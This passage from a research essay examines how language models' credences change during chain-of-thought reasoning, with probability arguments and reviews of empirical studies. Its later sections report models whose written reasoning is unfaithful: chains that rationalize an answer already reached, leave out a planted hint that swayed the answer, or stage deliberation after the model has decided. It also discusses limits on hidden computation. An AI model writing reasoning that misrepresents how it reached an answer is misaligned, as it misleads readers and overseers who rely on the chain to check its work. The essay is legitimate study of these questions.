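The theorems describe what happens as the number of days goes to infinity, and they set no useful limit on how long the learning takes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if we set all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to zero, the new sequence is still a logical inductor. The same is true if we ruin the prices on the first million days, because a trader can make only a limited profit from a limited number of bad days. The criterion therefore implies nothing about a single credence at a single time. The bettor can't use it to decide what to think about the 87,653rd digit this afternoon, though it does imply that answering such questions badly forever would be a mistake.

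The algorithm is also far too slow to use. To set a day's prices, it checks possible price lists one after another against every way of labelling the traded sentences true or false. Fifty sentences have about a million billion labellings. Its inventors call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm doesn't select which sentences to work on, either. Good's chess program could direct its search to the positions that mattered, but a logical inductor works through whatever the proof process and the traders supply.

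Some limits of logical induction apply to any computable method. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed that a reasoner who checks more and more instances of a general claim and finds them all true should approach certainty that the claim holds for every number. As Garrabrant and colleagues explain, no computable method can meet this condition while also approaching credences that obey the axioms. A logical inductor does not meet Gaifman's condition. If a generalization is true but the axioms can't prove it, the inductor's confidence approaches a limit below 1, however many instances it has checked.

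Gaifman returned to the subject in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), which considers the credences of a reasoner who can carry out only a limited amount of deduction. She considers a limited set of sentences, and her credences must respect the logical connections that her resources let her find. If further work reveals more connections, her credences must change to fit them. This account is closer to Hacking's than to logical induction because it applies to a person's opinions at a given moment rather than only in the long run.

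Gaifman also wanted to explain where probabilities for arithmetical statements could come from. Prime numbers provide an example. About one in 230 numbers with a hundred digits is prime, so that is a sensible credence that a number is prime for someone who knows only its length. If she sees that the last digit is odd, her credence should double to about 1 in 115. If she adds up the digits and finds that 3 doesn't divide the number, it should rise again to about 1 in 77. Each step is pure computation on a number she already had, and each changes her credence by a definite amount.

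The weak point is the choice of comparison, because the same number belongs to many collections, such as the odd numbers or the numbers one less than a power of 2, and the proportion of primes differs among them. Gaifman accepted that such credences shift with the context in which someone considers the question. That is probably right as a description of people, but it means that two careful reasoners who are equally skilled at arithmetic may reasonably disagree about how likely the same number is to be prime.

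Garrabrant and colleagues proved their theorems for infinite sequences of prices, and the theorems don't carry over to a model's chain of thought, which is finite. Any finite run of credences, sensible or absurd, could be the start of a logical inductor's sequence. So even if something in the model plays the part of a credence, no chain of thought could show that the model meets the logical induction criterion, and we can't infer that a model is calibrated from the fact that logical inductors are.

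The idea of the trader can still be useful for a large but finite set of questions. A researcher could record a model's credences partway through its reasoning and look for a simple rule that would make money by betting against them. If answers that the model rates at 0.8 turn out to be right 95% of the time in geometry and 60% in algebra, a trader that knows only the subject of each question can profit, because the model's credences don't fully account for the subject, which would have been easy to do.

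## What happens to a model's credences as it reasons

By a standard result in probability theory, a reasoner's credences should not drift in a direction that a researcher can foresee. If a model's confidence in some kind of claim usually rises while it reasons, the researcher could make money by buying bets on those claims from the model early and selling them back later at a higher price. Several recent studies test language models against this no-drift condition or related ones, and their results are harder to interpret than they look.

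### The martingale condition

Suppose a reasoner is about to learn exactly one of several results, E₁, E₂ and so on. By the axioms, her credence in H is the sum of her credences in "H and E₁", "H and E₂" and the rest, which gives the law of total probability:

Cr(H) = Cr(E₁) × Cr(H given E₁) + Cr(E₂) × Cr(H given E₂) + …

Every term here is a credence she holds now. But if she is going to conditionalize, Cr(H given E₁) is also the credence she will have in H if she learns E₁. The right-hand side is then the average of her possible later credences, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. Her present credence equals this average, which is the martingale condition. She may still expect to change her mind, as long as the possible rises and falls balance when weighted by their probabilities. For example, if her credence in H is 0.9 and she is about to learn whether H is true, her credence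 will probably rise by 0.1, but she thinks there is a one in ten chance that it will fall by 0.9.

The derivation can apply to results from calculation as well as observation. Before the bettor on π calculates the digit, she has a credence of 0.1 in each of the ten possible answers. Her credence that the digit is 7 will become 1 if she gets a 7 and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, which equals her current credence. This works only if she treats the possible results of her own thinking as things she might discover, as Hacking's longer list of possibilities lets her do. A logically omniscient reasoner satisfies the condition trivially, because its credence about the digit never changes.

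The chess player who overlooked the knight move couldn't have listed it among her possible discoveries, but she could have listed the credences she might end up with. Suppose she trusts her later self, meaning that conditional on the analysis leaving her 40% confident, she is 40% confident now, and likewise for every other figure. Then the law of total probability, applied to her possible later credences, gives the martingale condition again. Logical inductors satisfy this trust condition in the long run. People sometimes shouldn't trust their later selves in this way. Someone who knows that she talks herself into things can foresee that an hour's thought will take her from 0.6 to 0.8, and this gives her no reason to adopt 0.8 now.

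A reasoner can lose money for certain if her credence differs from the credence she expects to have after a calculation, and she accepts that her later credences will set her prices. Suppose her credence in H is 0.6, and she thinks the calculation is equally likely to leave her at 0.9 or at 0.5, so she expects to end up at 0.7. A bookie buys a $1 ticket on H from her for $0.60. He also sells her, for $0.20, a ticket that pays $0.40 if she ends up at 0.9. She considers both trades fair. After the calculation, he sells the ticket on H back to her at her new price. If that is $0.90, he has taken in $1.10 and paid out $1.00. If it is $0.50, he has taken in $0.70 and paid out $0.60. He gains $0.10 either way, without needing to know more than she does about how the calculation will turn out.

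The philosopher David Lewis devised this kind of argument. In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) calculate how much such a bookie can take when liabilities are limited. If D is the gap between the present credence and the expected later one, the bookie can take D / (1 + D) of the victim's initial wealth, or about 9% in the example. They study statistical models that update on new data, and they don't discuss pure computation, but the trades are the same whether the later credence comes from an observation or a calculation. They also point out that the loss reveals inconsistency rather than inaccuracy; a reasoner can satisfy the martingale condition and still be wrong about nearly everything.

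### Predictable changes of mind

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for drift in six language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. Some of their questions came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket. Others were contested opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum whose users invite people to argue them out of something. The rest asked whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each model reasoned step by step, and a separate judge model estimated the probability of the claim at the start and after each step. He and colleagues then fitted a straight line:

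change in credence = slope × earlier credence + constant.

The slope is the Martingale Score. If the earlier credence doesn't predict the change, the slope is zero apart from chance variation. If the slope is positive, high credences tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

They ran each model without special instructions, with an instruction to think critically, and with an instruction to argue only for its existing belief. Six models, three kinds of question and these three prompts made 54 settings for chain-of-thought reasoning, and the slope was positive in 51 of them. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView. They report 0.086 for paper decisions, but that is the mean of the slopes' absolute values; the mean with signs included is about 0.057. All three negative slopes came from paper decisions under the instruction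 to argue for the existing belief, which should have raised the slope.

These figures are for a single step of reasoning. At a slope of 0.103, a claim with credence 0.8 gains about 0.06 more in one step than a claim with credence 0.2, and the effect can build up over many steps. When two copies of a model debated the question instead, 12 of the 18 forecasting slopes were negative, though none differed significantly from zero.

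Larger slopes went with worse forecasts. He and colleagues measured error with the Brier score, the average squared distance between a forecast and the outcome. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. In chain-of-thought forecasting, a slope of zero corresponded to a score slightly better than 0.25, and a slope of 0.04 to a score slightly worse. The association held when they controlled for factors such as the choice of model and prompt. They acknowledge that they couldn't show the same link for paper acceptance decisions, which they suggest are too noisy a standard.

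The credences in this study come from the judge, usually GPT-4o, which was told to answer as an independent observer. The study therefore measures how a chain of thought changes a reader's credences, which may differ from how it changes whatever serves as a credence in the model that wrote it. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at about 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other models, and at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people who each rated about twenty problems.

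Agreement between judges doesn't rule out a shared mistake. The judge received the whole chain at once and had to rate each step as if it hadn't seen the later ones. Suppose two claims both deserve a credence of 0.5 at first, and fair reasoning then establishes one and refutes the other. If the endings influence the judge's first ratings, it might give 0.6 to the claim that turns out true and 0.4 to the other. The higher claim then rises and the lower one falls, so hindsight alone produces a positive slope. Random errors in the ratings have the opposite effect, because a claim the judge happens to rate too high will usually come down at the next step. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

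DeepSeek R1, the only reasoning model of the six, showed significantly less entrenchment than the others. But He and colleagues didn't study trained reasoning systematically, and one model from early 2025 is weak evidence about the reasoning models of late 2026.

### A slope can come from the starting point

Even with perfect measurements, a positive slope wouldn't show that the reasoning was biased. A model might first give a credence of 0.6 to 100 claims, 80 of which are true, and 0.4 to another 100, 20 of which are true. Suppose it then reasons flawlessly about each claim and becomes certain of the truth. Its average credence rises from 0.6 to 0.8 in the first group and falls from 0.4 to 0.2 in the second. The changes are +0.2 and −0.2, so when the first credence is 0.2 higher, the change is 0.4 higher, and the slope is 2.

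That slope is about twenty times the average for r/ChangeMyView, and He and colleagues would interpret it as extreme entrenchment. But the reasoning contained no errors. The slope came from the first credences, which were too close to 0.5. If the model had started at 0.8 and 0.2, the slope would have been zero.

Starting out overconfident has the opposite effect. Suppose that 70% of the claims rated 0.9 are true, and 30% of the claims rated 0.1. The same flawless reasoning now lowers the average credence in the first group by 0.2 and raises it in the second by 0.2, so the slope is −0.5 and the model looks very open-minded. If an overconfident model also favours its existing opinions as it reasons, the two faults can cancel out, leaving a slope near zero.

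The timid model can satisfy the martingale condition. When it rates a claim at 0.6, it may well expect to find the claim true with a probability of 0.6. The condition concerns what a reasoner expects, while the Martingale Score measures what happens on average over many questions, which may not match those expectations. A positive slope shows that a trader could profit from the model's credences, but not whether the error lies in the first credence or the later reasoning.

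Where the right answers are available, we can find out by checking the later credences against them. If claims that went from 0.6 to 0.8 turn out true 80% of the time, the model's initial credence was too low, but if only 60% turn out true, the reasoning added unwarranted confidence. In He and colleagues' forecasting experiments, the final forecasts were about as good as answering 0.5 every time, so those models weren't reasoning flawlessly, and entrenchment is a more plausible explanation there than in the imaginary case. We can't run this check on r/ChangeMyView, where the slopes were largest, because it has no answer key.

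A reasoner can also pass the test without learning anything. Suppose that whenever its credence in a claim is 0.7, it stops thinking and picks at random, becoming certain the claim is true with probability 0.7 and certain it is false with probability 0.3. This reasoning is worthless, but it produces no drift in the reasoner's credences.

### Coherence across answers and across questions

If a question has a short list of possible answers, we can read the model's probability for each one directly, without a judge. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with multiple-choice questions in *From Drift to Coherence*. They had a model answer the same question repeatedly in one continuous text, so that it saw its earlier answers each time. They then compared its probabilities at a given point with its average probabilities several answers later. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered a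 commonsense question this way, its average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Showing the model a few answers it had given independently beforehand reduced the drift, as did extra training that pulled its early probabilities towards its later ones.

Repeating an answer is not much like reasoning. A model's own random choice of option B is no evidence that B is correct, so an ideal reasoner would keep its probabilities fixed as it repeated its answers. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model may be learning from its answers how uncertain it is, since they vary more when it is less sure.

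Less drift didn't always mean better calibration. On a set of commonsense questions, showing Llama five earlier answers raised its accuracy from 50% to 78%, which is no better than asking it once in the usual way. But its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.127 to 0.197. Adding the extra training reduced the error to 0.067. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian reasoning but doesn't ensure calibration.

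The derivation of the martingale condition also assumed that the reasoner obeys the probability axioms at each moment, and language models often don't. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked for the probability that the next return would fall in various ranges, measured in standard deviations. They asked each of the 14 questions in a separate session. One model gave 0.4000 for "between −1 and 0", 0.3833 for "between 0 and 1", and 0.8167 for "between −1 and 1". The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so the last figure should have been the sum of the first two, 0.7833.

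A model with these credences can't satisfy the martingale condition by conditionalizing. Suppose it is about to learn whether the return is negative. Its present credence in the wide range is 0.8167, but its expected later credence is the sum of its credences in the two parts, 0.7833, which is about 0.03 lower.

Andrews and Sarkar calculated the largest profit a bookie could guarantee per dollar staked against each model's answers. It ranged from about 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, although more coherent models tended to be more accurate. Irrelevant remarks, such as a mention that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent.

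When GPT-OSS-120B got all 14 questions in one prompt, the guaranteed profit almost disappeared. The longer prompt added related questions but no information about the stock, so the improvement came from pure computation. The connections between the questions made a difference only once the model processed them together, as with Hacking's student and her complicated formula.

Training models to be coherent is appealing because checking for coherence requires no answer key. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes doing this with an adversary that searches for bets the model is bound to lose. Such training would need to be combined with training for accuracy, because a model can be coherent and still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a perfectly coherent forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

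### Weighing evidence that is already in the prompt

Reasoning can also change a model's state of opinion without changing its current credence. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses of an unfamiliar coin and someone who has seen twenty heads in forty may both give heads a credence of 0.5, but the next toss should change the first person's credence much more. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a belief's weight as the number of new observations it is worth, and measures this weight in language models.

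They prompted models with the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a list of outcomes or as totals, followed by 16 further tosses, and asked for the probability of heads on the next toss. An ideal reasoner would give the 64 tosses four times the weight of the 16. Suppose 48 of the first 64 tosses and 4 of the last 16 were heads. Apart from a small correction for prior opinion, the right answer is 52/80, or 0.65. A model that treats the first 64 tosses as if there were only 20, with the same share of heads, will answer 19/36, or about 0.53.

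When three models from the Qwen family answered directly, they treated a list of 64 tosses as worth between 17 and 30 tosses. When the prompt gave totals instead, the figure ranged from 16 to 107. After the models reasoned, they treated both forms as worth between 58 and 67 tosses. They did this by adding the old and new counts and calculating a proportion from the result, a method each model used in at least 94% of its chains of thought.

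Counting introduced new errors. The models reached the right proportion in at least 94% of cases when given totals, but in only 64% to 79% when given a list. When Qwen3.8-27B miscounted in a way that affected the result, its answer matched the miscount in 179 of 183 cases. So reasoning corrected how much weight the models gave the evidence, but they sometimes got the evidence itself wrong. Reasoning also couldn't supply a weight that was missing from the prompt. When the models were told only that a fairly reliable source had given a probability for heads, they tried different rules for combining the report with the new tosses, and gave the report as much weight as 3 to 9 observations.

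Some models don't need to write out the counts. With its reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol weighted a list of 64 tosses as if it contained 67 to 72, though it gave totals too little weight. Gemini 4 Argon weighted both lists and totals as close to 64 tosses. Li and colleagues could see only these models' replies, so they can't say whether some hidden computation took the place of written counts.

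Li and colleagues don't connect their experiment with the problem of old evidence, but the two are alike. All the tosses are in the prompt before the model starts to reason, just as Mercury's orbit was common knowledge before Einstein's calculation. The model observes no new tosses, yet the old ones come to count for more. In the example based on Sprenger's theorem, the physicist's discovery likewise raised the likelihood ratio of a fact she already knew. For the coin, compare the hypothesis that it lands heads 75% of the time with the hypothesis that it is fair. If 48 of 64 tosses are heads, the likelihood ratio is

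1.5⁴⁸ × 0.5¹⁶,

or about 4,300. For 15 heads in 20 tosses it is only about 14. A model that treats 64 tosses like 20 is therefore greatly underestimating evidence that it already has, and counting the tosses corrects this.

The model learns how many heads are in a list, which is simpler than learning how a theory is related to a fact, as Einstein did. This is still logical learning, because the number of heads follows from the list. If the model's credence in heads was already about 0.75 before the new tosses, counting the heads may not change it, and a test that only looked for drift in that credence would then miss the learning.

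Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, provide broader evidence that reasoning helps models use what they have already observed. In their game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds and then names the biased one. Guiomar and colleagues separated losses from uninformative presses from losses from wrong conclusions. In eight models, extended reasoning reduced the losses from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points and the losses from uninformative presses by only 3.0. With extended reasoning, several models drew conclusions at least as well as people, but people were still better at choosing buttons.

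### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Longer reasoning can make a model less accurate, which suggests that reasoning doesn't always make better use of the evidence. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks built to show this effect. On a simple counting question with distracting information added, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 became less accurate when they reasoned for longer. In other tasks, models began with reasonable assumptions and gave them up for spurious correlations. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, however, accuracy stayed high with extended reasoning.

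*Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports a similar pattern. For each question, the researchers sampled five answers and sorted them by length. With ordinary prompts, the longer answers were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on two others. With misleading material in the prompt, the longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark and for every model.

Comparisons between long and short answers can mislead because a model may write more when it is stuck. In that case the difficulty causes the length, and cutting the reasoning short wouldn't help. A commenter raised this problem when Gema and colleagues summarised their work on the forum LessWrong.

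Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, avoided this by following single chains. They took models that reason about images, interrupted them after each step, and made them answer immediately. Stopping each chain the first time it gave the correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 percentage points on average. But only someone with the answer key can tell when to stop. A model that guessed at random among four options at each of ten steps would give the right answer at least once in 94% of chains, though without the key no stopping rule could raise its accuracy above 25%.

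Caldarella and colleagues reply that lucky guesses should be more common on multiple-choice questions, but models lost correct answers about twice as often on open-ended ones (24% against 11%). This is evidence against pure guessing, but it doesn't rule out that a model alternates between two plausible answers and so reaches the right one before settling on the wrong one.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) ran a better test in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. They found 379 points at which a small version of DeepSeek-R1 had a correct answer, choosing them without looking at how the chains ended, and had the model continue four times from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. At 348 of the points the model kept its answer all four times, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses. This figure makes stopping look better than it is, because the test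 started only from correct answers, which continuing can't improve. The model doesn't know which of its answers are correct, and continuing also gives it the chance to fix the wrong ones.

They also explain why graphs of accuracy against length often slope downwards, since such graphs usually include only the chains still running at each length. Suppose that three of four chains have the right answer, and two of those three then finish. Accuracy among the remaining chains drops from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. When Zhou and colleagues followed the same chains from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, accuracy among those still running rose by 8.5 points in the small model and 20 points in a larger one. The whole decline came from easy problems finishing early. Using the answer key to stop every chain at its best point would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 points in the small model and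 2.5 in the larger.

An experiment by Zhou and colleagues also casts doubt on whether the answers a model would give if it had to stop reasoning at once express its credences. At 90 points where the small model had a correct answer, they inserted a sentence claiming that there had been a mistake and giving a wrong answer. The model was then right only 32% of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 94% of the time when it could go on reasoning, almost as often as without the insertion. If the immediate answers express its credences, anyone familiar with the experiment could have predicted which way those credences were about to move.

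Reasoning can lose some correct answers without violating Good's theorem, which says that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. The bettor in Hacking's example would guess A with a credence of 0.4, and her calculations are right 90% of the time. If her credences are accurate, calculating will change a right answer to a wrong one in 0.4 × 0.1, or 4%, of such cases, and a wrong answer to a right one in 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. A researcher who counted only the right answers she lost would mistakenly conclude that she was overthinking.

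When average accuracy on the same questions really falls, at least one of the theorem's premises must be false, or the reasoner's expectations must be wrong. The time and compute spent on thinking can't explain the fall, because these studies score only accuracy. Sometimes the options change during reasoning. A model that reaches its token limit may never give an answer, like a bettor whose offer expires while she calculates. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, 44% of the small model's reasoning chains hit the limit, compared with 11% at 16,384.

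In other cases, the model comes to believe something false. Caldarella and colleagues examined 4,842 reasoning chains in which the model had lost a correct answer, and found mostly faulty logic and misread images, with few arithmetic errors. A model that misreads a diagram and then reasons correctly from its mistake is in the same position as Bob with his tree.

Distracting information makes a different premise fail, which is that the reasoner conditionalizes on what it learns. Conditionalizing on an irrelevant detail would leave every credence unchanged, because the detail has a likelihood ratio of 1. A model that changes its answer because of such a detail is updating in some other way. A model also fails to conditionalize when it gives up a sensible assumption for a weak correlation, because it treats the correlation as stronger evidence than it is.

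This also affects the decision whether to keep thinking. Reason and colleagues studied statistical models that have to choose which observation to make next. Several standard formulas estimate how informative an observation will be, and they agree for a model that satisfies the martingale condition. For every approximate model in the study, the formulas gave different choices in a substantial share of cases. A language model estimating the value of another thousand tokens would face a similar difficulty if its present credences didn't match the ones it could expect to have afterwards. If it could foresee that irrelevant details would mislead it, Good's theorem would give it no reason to continue, even if the extra tokens were free.

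## Whether the written reasoning produced the conclusion

Reasoning can improve a model's answer only if the answer is still undecided when the reasoning starts. Sometimes a model settles on an answer almost at once, then writes several paragraphs as if it were still deciding. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. If the model reached the answer another way and then wrote an argument for it, the chain is a rationalization, and it may give neither the model nor its reader reason to be more confident in the answer.

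Like any other evidence, a written argument for a hypothesis H supports H only if the argument was more likely to appear if H was true than if it was false. If the model would have written the same argument either way, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a reader's odds on H should not change, however convincing the text is.

The answer can be good evidence even when the chain isn't, because a reader can trust it on the model's record, as she did with the digit of π. In general,

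ratio for answer and chain = ratio for the answer × ratio for the chain, given the answer,

and for a pure rationalization the last factor is 1.

A rationalization resembles a theory built to fit a known fact. Sprenger, writing about scientific theories, says that old evidence seems to confirm a theory T "at least if T was invented on independent grounds". A model's reasoning lacks independent grounds if the model picks its steps because they lead to answer B. The model was bound to reach B, so reaching it should not change the model's credence in B.

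### A derivation that might be wrong

Most derivations fall somewhere between a proof and a rationalization. The physicist who knew E, the advance of Mercury's perihelion, raised her credence in T from 0.58 to 0.73 when she discovered R, that T entails E. Suppose she had instead given the derivation to a model that makes mistakes, and learned only that the model reported R. The model reports R 90% of the time when T entails E and 20% of the time when it doesn't.

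Her credences in the four combinations that are still possible, before she scales them to add up to 1, are:

| | R true | R false |
|---|---|---|
| **T true** | 0.150 | 0.045 |
| **T false** | 0.056 | 0.084 |

To update on the report, she multiplies the first column by 0.9 and the second by 0.2:

T: 0.150 × 0.9 + 0.045 × 0.2 = 0.1440
not-T: 0.056 × 0.9 + 0.084 × 0.2 = 0.0672

Her new credence in T is 0.1440 / 0.2112, or about 0.68. This assumes that the report depends only on whether T entails E, not on whether T is true.

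If the model reports an entailment equally often whether or not there is one, she multiplies both columns by the same number and her credence stays at 0.58. At the original rates, the report can raise her credence only because her credence would have dropped, to about 0.41, if the model had failed to find an entailment.

In this example, reducing false reports helps her more than reducing missed entailments. If the model never missed an entailment but still made false reports 20% of the time, her confidence would rise to only 0.69 after its report. If it missed as many as before but made false reports only 5% of the time, her confidence could rise to 0.72. So she should probably ask the model whether T entails E, because asking it to show that T entails E invites a derivation whether or not the entailment holds.

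### The same answer to opposite questions

A model that is biased towards an answer before it processes the facts may give that answer to two questions whose correct answers differ. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested for this with 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?". They asked each of 15 models every question ten times, requesting step-by-step reasoning.

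One pair concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote in one chain that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and wrongly answered no. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

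These figures give a likelihood ratio. For a reader who has no idea where the two places are, the model says no 99% of the time when no is right and 63% of the time when it is wrong, so a no has a ratio of only about 1.6. If all its other answers were yes, a yes has a ratio of 0.37 / 0.01, or 37. She couldn't guess this from the chains, since the ones that end in no also read like sensible arguments. (Arcuschin and colleagues chose this pair to illustrate the problem, so most pairs would look better.)

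A pair counted as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, and the difference matched the model's general bias towards yes or no on questions of that type. The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was slightly higher with a budget of 64,000 tokens. It invented reasons for a yes or a no on some questions where, with the smaller budget, it had said that it lacked the information. All of these models are well over a year old.

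Faulty recall is a possible explanation besides rationalization. Changing the wording of a question might change which facts a model recalls, and a chain that reports those facts could be faithful even if some of them are false. Arcuschin and colleagues reply that in a typical model, 18% of the unfaithful pairs involved a change of argument with no change in the facts. In about half of the pairs, only the facts changed, so faulty recall could explain many of these. The explanation makes little difference to the likelihood ratio. If the model tends to say no regardless of the truth, its no is weak evidence, whether that tendency affects its logic or its memory.

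### Hints that the chain leaves out

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues deliberately biased prompts and showed that this could change models' answers without the explanations mentioning the bias. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) described cutting a model's written reasoning short to see whether its answer would change.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) traced how a planted hint affects a model's answer. They gave a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a remark such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. On 40 questions, the remark raised the share of responses giving the hinted answer by at least ten percentage points. For each of these questions, they picked a chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the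 prompt and had the model continue from the first sentence of that chain, then from the first two, and so on, generating 100 completions from each point.

The model finished with the hinted answer more often when it was given more of the chain, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint had affected many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in chains written with a hint.

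The text swayed a model that had never seen the hint, so it helped to produce the answer. But it was poor evidence for the answer, because if the professor had favoured C, the model would probably have written a chain leaning towards C. So a chain can cause an answer and still have a likelihood ratio close to 1. A reader who doesn't know about the hint can't see this from the text. The 40 questions include only questions on which the hint worked, so they don't show how often this happens.

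### When the model settled on its answer

A more direct approach is to find out when the model settled on its answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tried three methods on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The first was to train a probe, a small program that predicts the final answer from the numerical activity inside the model. The second was to interrupt the model and make it answer at once. The third was to have another language model read the chain so far and judge whether the text had reached an answer.

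On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test that relies mostly on recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before a conclusion appeared in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe and the outside reader improved along the chain. The gap in rates was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS's text therefore lagged behind its internal state even on the hard questions.

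In one MMLU example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted the model's answer with over 90% confidence before the chain of thought began. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through the four options three times, and the probe's confidence never changed. In another example, about Python, the model initially favoured an answer that was right for Python 2. At step 38 it wrote that the question concerned Python 3, and both the answer in the text and the probe's prediction changed.

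The gap between probe and reader can reflect more than rationalization, because the outside reader had to wait until the text indicated an answer, and text can help the model reach an answer before indicating it. A probe's ability to predict the answer also doesn't show that the model had finished working on the question. Zhou and colleagues found that a model forced to answer immediately after a misleading insertion was usually wrong, though it nearly always recovered if allowed to continue. On MMLU, however, stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of its accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens, so most of the later text evidently made no difference to the answer.

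Visible second thoughts are some evidence that the model was still undecided. In the MMLU chains where the probe was confident throughout, 2.0% of the steps were reconsiderations, sudden realizations or changes of direction, compared with 4.5% in the other chains. So a step of this kind is only about twice as likely if the model was really unsure.

The early answers can still be reliable. If a model knows what a historical term means, its immediate answer may be right nearly every time. The reader can trust the answer because of that track record, but the three passes through the options that the model wrote afterward shouldn't make her more confident.

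### Errors planted in the chain

A chain of thought may contain everything a reader needs to infer the answer even if the model didn't use it to produce that answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) therefore distinguishes real reasoning from rationalization by whether the chain is necessary, meaning that changing it must change the answer.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) tested this on Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model. Jia and Mu took chains of reasoning that had led to correct answers, altered one step, cut off everything after it and had the model continue. The model followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Its normal accuracy on these benchmarks was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%. They conclude that the chain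 influences the answer more when the task is harder for the model.

The first comparison was uneven because the researchers had altered numbers in the school problems and verbal claims in the others. The model followed the error only 6.5% of the time when they made verbal changes to the school problems, but 64.5% of the time when they changed numbers in the multistep arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard. Task difficulty therefore mattered much more than the type of error.

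But the test can't show that the model ignores its chain on easy tasks. A model that still answers correctly after an error is planted may have noticed the error and corrected it. Jia and Mu used another language model as a judge to separate silent neglect of the error from explicit correction. The share of still-correct answers counted as neglect ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on how they worded the judge's instructions. The figures for wrong answers avoid this difficulty, but they depend on both how much the model relies on its text and how well it spots mistakes. A model trained for reasoning followed planted errors less often, probably because it checked its work.

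### Problems that need many steps in a row

Probes and planted errors both indicate that chains of thought matter more on harder problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar finding from earlier work, that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

Most current models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) points out that information can move up the stack, and across to later tokens, but not back down. A result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token. If a computation needs more successive steps than one trip up the stack allows, some of it has to go through the text.

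The relevant measure is the number of steps that must be done in sequence, because a transformer can do a huge number of calculations in parallel. Adding a thousand numbers takes only ten rounds if you add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on. Other problems seem to have no such shortcut. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning a series of decisions whose outcomes are uncertain. If some widely believed conjectures are true, computations with few sequential steps can't solve this problem in general.

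Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do between one readable step and the next, counted in simple operations that must happen in order. For the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the calculated upper limit is 11,662. Doubling the text's length adds only 20 to this limit. Writing a thousand tokens, by contrast, lets the model make a thousand passes through its layers, each building on the results of the last.

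Xu and Sato (2026) explain in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* that a transformer of fixed depth can solve only a limited class of problems without a chain of thought. With one, it can carry out a long computation one operation at a time, writing down each result for later steps to use.

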